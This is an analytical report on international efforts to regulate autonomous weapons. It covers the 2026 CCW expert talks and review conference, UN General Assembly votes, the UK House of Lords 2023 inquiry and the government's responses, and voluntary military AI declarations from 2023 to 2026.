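By August 2026 the chair had turned the boxes into a draft report. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but proposed two additions.

One ICRC proposal was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would get hold of these weapons once armies had them.

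The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which do not become civilian objects when their use changes. The ICRC gives the contrasting example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day and then returns to its ordinary route. An autonomous weapon that attacks such buses may strike after the troops have left.

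Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people and those beyond meaningful human control. All three proposals, including the chair's, have two tiers, but they differ on how much belongs in the prohibited tier. Under the chair's drafts, a weapon that targets soldiers in open country could be lawful if its user could anticipate and limit its effects, whereas the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would ban it outright.

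### What the September report lost

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the end of the session in the early hours of 5 September. According to a Washington Post report retold in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the final day revising the text. The UN's cameras were off and civil-society observers had to leave the room. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number in many other delegations.

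Comparing the December text, the drafts of the following summer and the final report shows that the text did not simply shrink:

| Provision | 18 December 2025 | June–July 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Included | Included | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Absent | Included | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
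| Legal review after significant modification | Included | Included | Removed |

Brazil told a preparatory meeting the next week that the references to predictability, reliability and traceability had been in "all the previous versions", but they are not in the December text. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports that participants at a January consultation asked for them to be restored. The words returned by June and disappeared again in September. The retreat therefore looks larger in comparison with the summer drafts than with the December text, although the other three losses appear in both comparisons.

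Human Rights Watch also notes that the report no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, and that it applies only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts cited all international law. The Post added that the two delegations had deleted a requirement for people to review certain targets identified by AI before an attack. The December text contained no requirement that specific. Norway regretted the loss of a rule, similar to a measure in Box III, that a person must authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The restriction to military objects had already been removed by July, as the ICRC complained in its working paper.

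Some accounts of who demanded these cuts are more specific than others. The Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, blamed the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states", including those two. At the preparatory meeting, Austria said only that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

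At the same meeting the American delegate said the group had simply needed more time on some matters, including when and how to review modified weapons. Norway, which wanted a stronger text, also said that some measures were not ready in time. Some deletions may therefore reflect unfinished drafting. That explanation is much less convincing for the deletion of predictability, which the ICRC had described a few weeks earlier as essential to meaningful human control.

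The report still has a two-tier structure, a characterisation of the weapon, measures against bias and the principle that responsibility stays with people. It also says that "control and human judgment" are necessary to comply with the law in armed conflict. Italy's delegate explained that people can exercise them "directly or indirectly", which could include a commander who launches a weapon without watching it. The ICRC welcomed the principle but said that the report restated general rules, while developers and users needed operational guidance.

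The deletions removed agreed language connecting the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks to unpredictable software, which the treaty's supporters will now have to negotiate again. They do not make any unlawful weapon lawful, and Panama insisted that nobody could interpret the elements as weakening the ban.

### The governments' positions

Russia wants the CCW to keep handling the subject without producing new law. Its delegate told the September meeting that existing law applies in full, that he saw no convincing case for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions", and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its "forms and methods", which would leave each state to judge its own compliance.

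The United States also considers existing law sufficient for now, but it offers a programme of work. In September it asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, expert subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. In November it submitted a five-year plan for a non-binding instrument. Israel was more guarded. It praised the September report, stressed that the elements did not prejudge the legal nature of any outcome, and said it was ready to continue discussions.

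India also asked for more time to deliberate. It opposed "stigmatization" of emerging technologies and any parallel process elsewhere, and suggested that states use the forum to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

China's position is harder to classify. In working papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without any human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, China could support a ban and give up hardly anything, because no army has much use for a weapon that it cannot stop. The ban would not cover the loitering munition if its operator could call off the dive. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations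 calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

The Guardian counted Ukraine, China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol in November 2026 or were ready to, according to РБК-Україна. Ukraine had some reason to oppose the protocol, since it uses increasingly autonomous drones and needs them against a larger army. But states risk little by saying they are ready to support a text that Russia can be relied on to block.

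The treaty's supporters agree that the time for general discussion is over. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway all asked in September for a mandate to negotiate. New Zealand and Brazil prefer a binding instrument, while Norway would combine binding rules with guidelines. Panama doubted whether more deliberation was worth the money and proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it had no negotiating mandate. The ICRC's representative opposed renewing the old mandate and repeatedly described it as finished.

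Press accounts conflict on the positions of France and Germany, and the transcript clarifies them a little. France said that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument" but that it would accept whatever won consensus. Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument". Neither said in that debate that the result had to be binding. A government can support negotiations without supporting a treaty, so reporters who treat the two as the same will disagree about its position.

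### The Seventh Review Conference

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, saying that "the risks have intensified", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference start negotiating binding rules. They wanted a treaty within a year, according to РБК-Україна.

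The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stopped before noon. Russia objected to observers, including the European Union and civil-society groups, taking part in the debate, and the parties could not adopt an agenda. Six hours later the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, was still trying to resolve what he called "our current procedural impasse". The Russian representative promised "full, positive and constructive support".

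Russia had raised the same objection at the parties' annual meeting in 2023, and the parties then held the whole meeting informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a repeat the following year. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) suggests that by November 2025 the parties were struggling to find a delegation willing to preside over the review conference. Campaigners said in 2026 that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia's objections from before that war became the main topic would be a better test of this claim, but its objections certainly reduced the number of critics in the room.

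The talks ended shortly before five o'clock on Saturday morning. The mandate asks states to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting. The experts have two years. They are also to recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported.

The verb "elaborate" was a concession. Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which drew on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Still, elaborating an instrument means drafting it, not just discussing it. In 2019 Russia sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. That committee,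 however, knew it was writing a convention. The Geneva experts have moved from formulating elements to drafting an instrument, but they could spend two years on it and still recommend a declaration.

Reports disagree about who prevented a stronger mandate:

- Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled and had not acted in good faith, whereas the American delegates had looked for a consensus statement.
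- Activists quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, though they blamed Russia for most of the obstruction.
- Khaama Press, retelling Reuters, named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposed binding rules, as did Africanews.
- The Guardian also listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

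These versions are compatible if obstructing the meeting is distinct from opposing a treaty. Russia appears to have obstructed the meeting, while a larger group opposed a treaty and had little need to obstruct anything as long as Russia was doing so. One European diplomat told The Guardian that there had not been enough political will to regulate these weapons, given the urgency.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty. She said a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed", and reminded reporters that Guterres had wanted one "negotiated and even concluded" by the end of 2026. The new timetable misses that date by at least two years. Procedural disputes had also kept the parties from reviewing how well they were applying the convention's existing protocols, which she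 thought very unfortunate at a time of so many wars.

The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put civilians at risk. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said the parties were "pushing the can down the road". The campaigners are right that the deadline was not met, but Nakamitsu also makes a fair point that the group now has something to draft. The November mandate is stronger than the 2023 mandate on the object of the work, but not on its legal force.

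### The General Assembly's votes

In New York, no single state has a veto. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes each autumn on a resolution about autonomous weapons, and the full General Assembly, or plenary, votes on it later. The same states can vote in both, so changes between the two counts often reflect which states were present.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary (for–against–abstaining) |
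|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Follows the committee vote |

The ICRC's figure of 163 comes from the committee vote of October 2026. The Straits Times names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained.

The most important change was in the position of the United States, which voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2025 one, after the change of administration in Washington, and opposed the text again in 2026. Israel abstained in 2023 and had joined the opponents by 2026. North Korea also abstained in 2023, then voted against in 2024 together with Russia and Belarus, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. India voted against in 2023 but was not among the opponents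 in 2024 or 2026.

The resolutions also became more demanding. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, the 2024 resolution set up informal consultations in New York, and by 2026 the text called for negotiations. A government could support the earlier request and oppose the later one without changing its mind about the weapons. But the vote total barely changed as the demands grew, which suggests that support for regulation is broad.

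Fewer states have clearly committed to binding rules than the 163 votes for the resolution in New York suggest. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that explicitly supported negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the CCW. In November, Reuters put the number of states that wanted binding rules relatively soon at around 100. The rest of the 163 had voted for an instrument in a nonbinding resolution but had made no equally clear commitment in Geneva.

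### Whether to leave the consensus forum

Campaigners have argued since at least 2021 that states supporting a treaty should negotiate one without the states that block it. In a press release that year, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said a minority was using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". It pointed to the treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which willing states negotiated outside the CCW. The campaign now wants negotiations to begin "with all those who are willing".

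The convention's recent record supports them. The Guardian wrote that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. Its parties adopted a binding protocol in 2003, but it covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war and does not restrict any weapon.

Diplomats argued in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if only countries that did not make autonomous weapons signed it. Singapore repeated the argument in September 2026, when it said that a binding instrument without the states that have significant capabilities would "hardly be considered effective". South Africa is a more awkward opponent for the campaigners because it wants a negotiating mandate but still warned against moving the talks out of the CCW.

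The sceptics are probably right about membership. The United States, Russia and Israel would stay out, China has made no commitment, and several European and Asian producers prefer non-binding rules. A treaty that began with only its current supporters would cover few of the weapons in use.

The mine ban shows that such a treaty can influence even states that don't join. The United States never joined it but restricted its own mines for years, partly because its allies had given theirs up. But the stigma against mines held best where nobody expected to fight a large war. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

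It would also be harder to attach to software. An investigator can find a mine in a field or the remains of a cluster bomb in a street. A drone that selected its own target may leave the same wreckage as one that a soldier steered, and changing a setting can turn a munition with two modes from a lawful weapon into a prohibited one. A treaty would need rules on records and disclosure that the mine ban did not need, and states that did not join would have no duty to keep the records.

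Even so, the sceptics' argument depends on consensus eventually bringing the producers into a binding treaty. It has not done so in twelve years, and any state could still decline to ratify a protocol adopted by consensus. If Russia and the United States will accept only guidance, staying in Geneva gains their signatures on a text that does not bind them. The choice may be between a binding treaty with few producers and a non-binding text with most of them.

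Stop Killer Robots (2026) told states that they had another procedural option if consensus failed, and Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention. That article lets a majority of parties, if they number at least 18, call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted are a majority of the convention's 128 parties. But states adopted the original convention by consensus, and Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way, so the majority could call the conference and still fail to get agreement on a protocol.

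The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, offers another model. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a consensus conference in March 2013. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. China joined in 2020, but Russia has not joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also take a text to the General Assembly in 2028, if the experts have produced a substantive enough one by then.

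## The British parliamentary inquiry of 2023 and the government's answers

In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, studied AI in weapons. It published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December. By convention, ministers reply in writing to a parliamentary committee's recommendations, and they had two months to do so. The government replied on 21 February 2024, about three weeks late, according to UK Parliament's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024). The reply covered all 36 of the committee's numbered conclusions and recommendations.

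### The committee and its witnesses

The Lords set up the committee in January 2023 at the suggestion of Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. Lord Lisvane, a former clerk of the House of Commons, chaired it. It had 13 members, according to one of them in PoliticsHome's *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare*. They included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces.

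Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave written evidence, reported in *Proceed with caution* (2023) that the inquiry heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. The group also noted that all the inquiry's members came from the political and military establishment. That makes it hard to dismiss the members' criticisms as hostility to the armed forces.

The witnesses disagreed about the technology. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* reports that lawyers and software engineers said AI could not judge the context of combat and probably never would. Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force officer working for the technology company Fujitsu, was more concerned with speed. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, he described financial markets where trades take 0.004 seconds and machines have to guard against other machines' errors.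 If combat develops in the same way, a human supervisor may be too slow to help.

Members also asked academics about automation bias. According to UK Parliament records, the peer chairing that session admitted to sometimes following a car's navigation system while doubting its directions. Houghton later called some of the witnesses "technical doom-mongers" and said their views on risk and timing had been extremely diverse. He declared advisory roles with three companies interested in defence AI, including the arms manufacturer Thales.

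### Recommendations and replies

The table below sets the main recommendations beside the answers in the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). "Accepted in words only" means that the ministry agreed with the aim but did not commit to the specific step.

| The committee's recommendation | Result in February 2024 | The government's answer |
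|---|---|---|
| Adopt operational definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused | A definition could become the starting point for a treaty banning useful systems |
| Ensure human control from design to deployment, especially over selecting and attacking targets | Accepted in words only | Control matters throughout, but the human role depends on context |
| Lead efforts to agree an effective international instrument quickly | Refused | Existing humanitarian law is enough, and the Geneva talks are the right forum |
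| Lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command | Refused | Britain will keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI" |
| Develop standards for testing autonomous weapons | Accepted in words only | Existing procedures are robust, and the ministry will update them as necessary |
| Set up an independent committee to overhaul AI procurement | Accepted in words only | Outside expertise is useful, and the ministry will examine options |
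| Publish the ethics panel's membership, terms of reference and minutes | Accepted | The ministry will publish them shortly |
| Publish annual spending on AI in defence | Accepted in words only | AI costs are hard to separate from the cost of larger programmes |
| Give Parliament time and information for scrutiny, and engage the public | Accepted in words only | Accountability is vital, but security limits consultation |

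The ministry also agreed to train the operators of autonomous weapons and to consider licensing them. It said a weapon should have a new legal review if an update materially changed it, but did not set the threshold the committee wanted. The Geneva experts removed a similar provision from their report in September 2026.

The House of Lords debated the reply on 19 April 2024. In the official transcript, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), Lisvane gave the government "two cheers". Lord Mitchell, another member, called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong" and complained that ministers had ignored his request for a way to keep the committee's findings up to date. As an example of why they needed updating, he said that the chip designer Nvidia had a single footnote in the committee's report and less than five months later was the third most valuable company on the American stock market.

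The government improved some of its answers during the debate. The defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said the ministry had now published the minutes of all six ethics panel meetings. In answer to a peer's question, he also gave spending figures of £115 million on AI research over three years, and probably about £400 million on AI in other activities. He did not commit the ministry to publishing these figures every year.

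The committee and the government were closer on an international instrument than their language suggests. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee's summary, accepts that the result could be either a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarify existing law. The committee did, however, want a prohibition on systems that could not comply with the law.

Minto told peers that swift agreement on an instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries", who would use it to restrain responsible countries while ignoring it themselves. Yet in its reply, the ministry listed Britain's own proposals in Geneva, including draft articles on autonomous weapons and an authoritative statement of how humanitarian law applies to them. Such a statement could have been one of the non-binding measures the committee was willing to accept. The government's objection therefore makes more sense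 against new legal prohibitions than against every kind of instrument.

### The refusal to define an autonomous weapon

In 2018 another Lords committee had already urged the government to bring its definition of "autonomous" into line with those of other countries. Army Technology reported the committee's warning that Britain could be "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". At the time, the ministry used the word only for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent. This test was much more demanding than selecting a target without further intervention, and hardly any existing weapon could meet it.

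By 2023 the ministry had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon. The Lords proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself after activation. This is close to the American definition, but the Lords' wording covers only lethal force. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in functions such as identifying or intercepting a target.

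The ministry had argued in written evidence that such terms had acquired meanings beyond their literal ones and that a narrow definition could soon be out of date. The committee replied that other states had adopted flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology. Lisvane told Airforce Technology that the government could amend a definition if somebody developed something unforeseen. The Pentagon's core definition has barely changed since 2012, which supports his argument.

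In its February reply, the ministry argued instead that campaigners and some states would treat any official definition as the first step towards a ban, and that Russia's war in Ukraine made this especially dangerous. It also objected that the proposed wording described what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls on it. A prohibition might therefore cover a system even if its users had prevented it from acting autonomously.

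The second objection has some merit. The loitering munition with two modes would count as fully autonomous under the Lords' wording even if soldiers always used the mode in which they approve each target. But Britain could adopt a definition without banning the weapons it covers. The United States has had a definition since 2012, which the Pentagon uses to decide which weapons need senior approval, while opposing a treaty.

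The best argument for the government's position came from Noam Lubell, a professor of international law, who told the committee that principles and rules should apply to whatever systems armed forces use, however anybody defines them. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he added that some of the problems may arise earlier in targeting, when software identifies an object, so a definition confined to weapons could miss them. But his argument is a reason to regulate more than autonomous weapons, and the government was using the lack of a definition to resist new rules.

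Other academics thought the vagueness was harmful. Lord Browne reminded the House that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had said the vagueness damaged cooperation between governments. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at Oxford, had warned that unscrupulous states could develop autonomous weapons without calling them that.

The difficulty also affects Britain's own assurances. Minto told the Lords that the country did not possess fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. In the same debate Lord Hamilton, a former armed forces minister, described the Royal Navy's Phalanx, a close-in gun that can open fire automatically. The Pentagon's definition covers such guns. The Lords' definition might not, depending on whether shooting down a missile counts as lethal force. The public cannot test the minister's statement without knowing which definition he had in mind.

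Hamilton argued that the Phalanx gun protects sailors, and he said witnesses from Stop Killer Robots had told the committee that their objections did not apply to it. Britain could therefore have called the gun autonomous without having to give it up, even in the campaigners' view.

### What Britain means by human control

The government accepted the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" but gave it a flexible meaning. It said Britain would achieve such control through "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a system's life. This involvement includes any point at which qualified people use their judgment to influence, direct or limit the system. Some of those people may be designers, testers or policy officials far from the attack.

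This is closer to the American standard than its wording suggests. The ministry said, for example, that a fast air-defence system might need more autonomy than would be appropriate in a crowded city. The example is sensible, but the reply sets no minimum human role when a weapon selects and attacks a target, the stage the committee had singled out.

Earl Attlee, who was not on the committee, showed the Lords why that moment matters. He imagined a drone finding an enemy armoured unit with its vehicles parked neatly in the open and its soldiers sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read that morale was collapsing would realise that the unit had given up, but an AI system might detect only the tanks.

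Attlee nevertheless expected armies to use such drones. In Ukraine each side jams the other's drone links, and he argued that a country fighting for survival would have to let its drones select their own targets if it could no longer control them. Jamming therefore creates a military need for autonomy, but it also cuts off the officer who might notice a surrender.

### The rules on dependable AI

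The Ministry of Defence put its principles into practice through *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. A Joint Service Publication gives instructions to the armed forces and the ministry's civilian staff. The ministry had issued JSP 936 internally by May 2024, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), and published the first part that November.

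JSP 936 covers far more than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images, proposes military plans or helps with personnel work, so it includes decision-support systems. The rules require each project to identify who is responsible, where people exercise control and how the system could affect people, including civilians and those targeted.

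Teams must also rate each system's ethical risk. The ministry's separate organisations can approve systems with minor or moderate risks, while major risks go to a department-wide body. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

For the loitering munition, the team would have to assess the effects of both modes. The team would define where the munition may operate, set performance targets and test whether the munition meets them. Limits on area, time or function could reduce the danger. Under the British rules, AI in weapons merits "special attention", but the level of approval still depends on the risk rating. The self-selecting mode would therefore not automatically require the most senior approval, whereas in the United States it would.

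That rating measures the risk that remains after the team has applied its safeguards, assuming they work as intended. This rewards teams for making a weapon safer. But if a team is too optimistic about a safeguard, such as the reliability of a radio link, a dangerous weapon could fail to reach senior officials for review.

The rules do not list forbidden weapons. The ministry says compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and expects that developers can make most concepts acceptable. It also accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. Article 36, the organisation behind the phrase "meaningful human control", wanted users to understand the particular attack as well.

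JSP 936 does not define an autonomous weapon, but it describes an autonomous system as one that acts on high-level goals and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. This wording closely follows the ministry's old definition but replaces "understanding" intent with "acting on" goals. An automated system, by contrast, performs only pre-programmed actions, so a close-in gun running fixed rules could count as automated in Britain but autonomous in the United States.

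The cover note describes the rules as in many ways an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Outsiders can read what teams must assess, but not the full method for doing it. The more detailed second part, which includes the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated guide made with the ministry's research laboratory.

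### The record since 2024

In April 2024, three months before Labour came to power, its defence spokeswoman in the Lords, Baroness Anderson, said that the lack of an agreed definition must make discussions with allies and industry harder. She also suggested an agreed framework as an alternative. In government, Labour published JSP 936, which provides a framework of sorts but no definition.

Since then, political pressure has mostly been to adopt military AI faster. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee criticised the gap between the ministry's ambitions for AI and its progress. The Strategic Defence Review that June made AI central to rebuilding the armed forces and proposed a digital "targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The government has also created a national armaments director to oversee procurement, as Labour had promised in opposition, but this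 management change does not meet the Lords' request for an independent committee on AI.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reviews how the department is applying JSP 936. Each major organisation in the ministry now has a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each must also send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by evidence. These measures strengthen internal accountability, but they would be more useful to Parliament if the ministry also disclosed which weapons had raised serious concerns and what officials did about them.

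The government does not appear to have adopted any of the three recommendations it refused outright. It still promises human control over nuclear command but voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2025. It still has not published a national definition of an autonomous weapon.

The closest thing to a change has come in Geneva, where Britain joined the consensus on the September 2026 report, which describes what an autonomous weapon is, and on the November mandate to draft an instrument by 2028. The Lords had asked for an instrument without insisting that it be binding, so the talks could still produce what they wanted. But in November The Guardian listed Britain among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, and the new deadline is more than four years after the committee called for a swift agreement.

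## Voluntary principles for military AI, 2023 to 2026

Britain prefers a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons and has already endorsed four such agreements on military AI in general. The United States drafted one in 2023. The other three came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started for governments, companies, academics and civil society. Since 2024 the same two countries have also sponsored a yearly resolution in the UN General Assembly. All these texts cover weapons and also decision-support systems, which the Geneva talks leave out, but none creates a legal duty.

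| Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, revised version, November 2023 | 47, rising to 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the closing day, later 45 | No | No |

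### The American declaration

On 16 February, as the first REAIM summit was ending in The Hague, the US State Department published its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* links the urgency to military investment in AI and the use of uncrewed vehicles already under way in combat in Ukraine.

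The declaration listed 12 practices for any military use of AI, from logistics software to weapons. It said states should have senior officials oversee the systems with the gravest consequences, give each system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life and train the people who rely on it. States should also be able to switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended. Much of this was already American policy. Three weeks earlier, the Pentagon had reissued Directive 3000.09, which has similar rules for weapons.

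One of the 12 practices asked states to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The State Department had revised the text and removed this practice by the time it announced the first endorsements in November. The revised version, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, also lacks the request that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase is the central standard of the Pentagon's own directive, so the United States asked less of other countries on this point than of its own weapons designers.

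Vergun's article for the Defense Department's news service, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), counted 47 endorsers and described the United States as "leading global efforts to build strong norms". Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 by March 2024. At that meeting, 161 people from 60 countries planned three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States would chair.

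Endorsers agreed to apply the declaration's measures and to release appropriate information about how they did so. The declaration sets no deadline for this and assigns no one to review the information.

### The three summits

The Call to Action from The Hague was the most general of the texts. It invited governments to write national strategies and principles, and it affirmed that people remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. It is the only one that both the United States and China endorsed, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu. The Dutch government announced an expert body at the summit, the Global Commission on REAIM, which reported in September 2025.

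Ninety-six countries sent officials to the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024. Lee, in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, reported for Reuters that the summit's document had more practical guidelines than the first one in the series. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said 61 states supported it. The text (REAIM, 2024) lists weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as the uses that deserve most attention. It also contains the series' only sentence on nuclear decisions, which calls it "especially crucial" to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing or carrying out a government's decision on nuclear use.

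The sentence closely follows the practice the State Department had removed from its own declaration ten months earlier. It is slightly narrower than the headlines suggested. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) shortened it to "all actions... concerning nuclear weapons employment", which sounds as if it covers everything in a nuclear force. The full sentence covers only actions critical to a decision, and each government can judge which actions qualify.

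China attended but did not sign. The nuclear principle alone is unlikely to have been the reason, because Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons two months later. However, the Seoul wording is broader than their statement because it also covers the information on which a leader bases that decision.

The third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, drew 85 governments. Only 35 signed the joint declaration on the closing day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Ermert (2026) noted in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the German technology site Heise, that this was not a majority. RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) eventually listed 45, just over half of the governments that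 attended. Endorsements therefore fell from Seoul's 61, but by less than the closing-day count of 35 suggests.

Observers have offered several explanations. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised the organisers, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Harjani and Liu cite the summit's delay from 2025 to 2026, poor relations between the United States and China, and European alarm that the United States might annex Greenland. Discomfort with concrete policies cannot be the whole explanation, because the American declaration was about as specific and 54 states endorsed it. The United States, which was recruiting endorsers in 2023, withheld its own endorsement in 2026.

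### What became stronger and what disappeared

The verbs in these documents matter because the principles are voluntary, and governments can be held only to the wording they accepted. Agreeing to "conduct" a review commits a government to more than agreeing to "encourage" the development of review procedures.

| Subject | Declaration, February 2023 | Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
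|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Human chain of command; appropriate levels of human judgment | Human chain of command | Humans stay accountable, and machines can never take over responsibility | States and individuals answer for acts and omissions |
| Legal review | A suggested way to ensure lawful use | A suggested way to ensure lawful use | Encourage effective procedures | "Conduct legal reviews", as existing obligations require |
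| Testing | Rigorous, throughout the system's life | Rigorous, throughout the system's life | Discuss testing protocols | Build testing into doctrine and purchasing |
| Nuclear decisions | Keep human control and involvement | Absent | "Especially crucial" to keep both | Absent |

The REAIM document from A Coruña is stronger on practical matters than the other summit texts. It asks states to keep audit trails, report incidents and tie each system to the uses it has been tested for. It suggests that they appoint a chief responsible AI officer or an equivalent, exchange visits to their research centres and set up channels for use in a crisis. It also warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions artificial superintelligence as a case to prepare for.

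The A Coruña text would permit both modes of the loitering munition described earlier. But a state that followed the text would know in which terrain its engineers had tested the target profile, and would have a record of whether a soldier or the software picked each launcher. A treaty restricting the second mode would need such records, although the text does not ask states to share them.

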